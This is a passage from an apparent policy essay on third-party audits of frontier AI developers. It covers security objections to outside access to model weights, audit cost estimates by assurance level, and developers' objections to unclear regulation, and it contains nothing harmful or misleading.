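Security is the strongest objection. Every outsider with white-box access is another person who could leak the weights or have a laptop stolen. Export controls may limit which foreign nationals can see some of the material, and privacy law restricts access to some datasets. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry one company's methods to another, even unintentionally.

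Companies planning a merger can reduce these risks by having a "clean team" study confidential files in a closed environment, while colleagues who could exploit the information stay out. An AI auditor could likewise divide the work so that no individual sees everything, and use monitored computers on the developer's premises. That would leave the developer running the machines, whereas having a neutral third party host the audit would move the weights to a second site. Security is therefore a good reason to control where the weights go and who sees them, but it does not justify letting the developer choose the auditor, pick the sample or approve the report, since an outsider can make those decisions without holding the weights.

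Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Companies that spend billions on computing can afford that. The demands on staff are probably harder to meet, because the engineers who can answer an auditor's questions are also preparing the next release, and continuous monitoring would require their help all year.

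Developers also object to unclear rules. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in an industry blueprint for a federal framework, including third-party audits, rely on methods and documents that do not yet exist. A law that required an AAL-3 audit next year would face the same problem. But many of Gujarat's changes need no new technology. A regulator could choose the auditor at random from an approved list, pay it from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat one in five tests.
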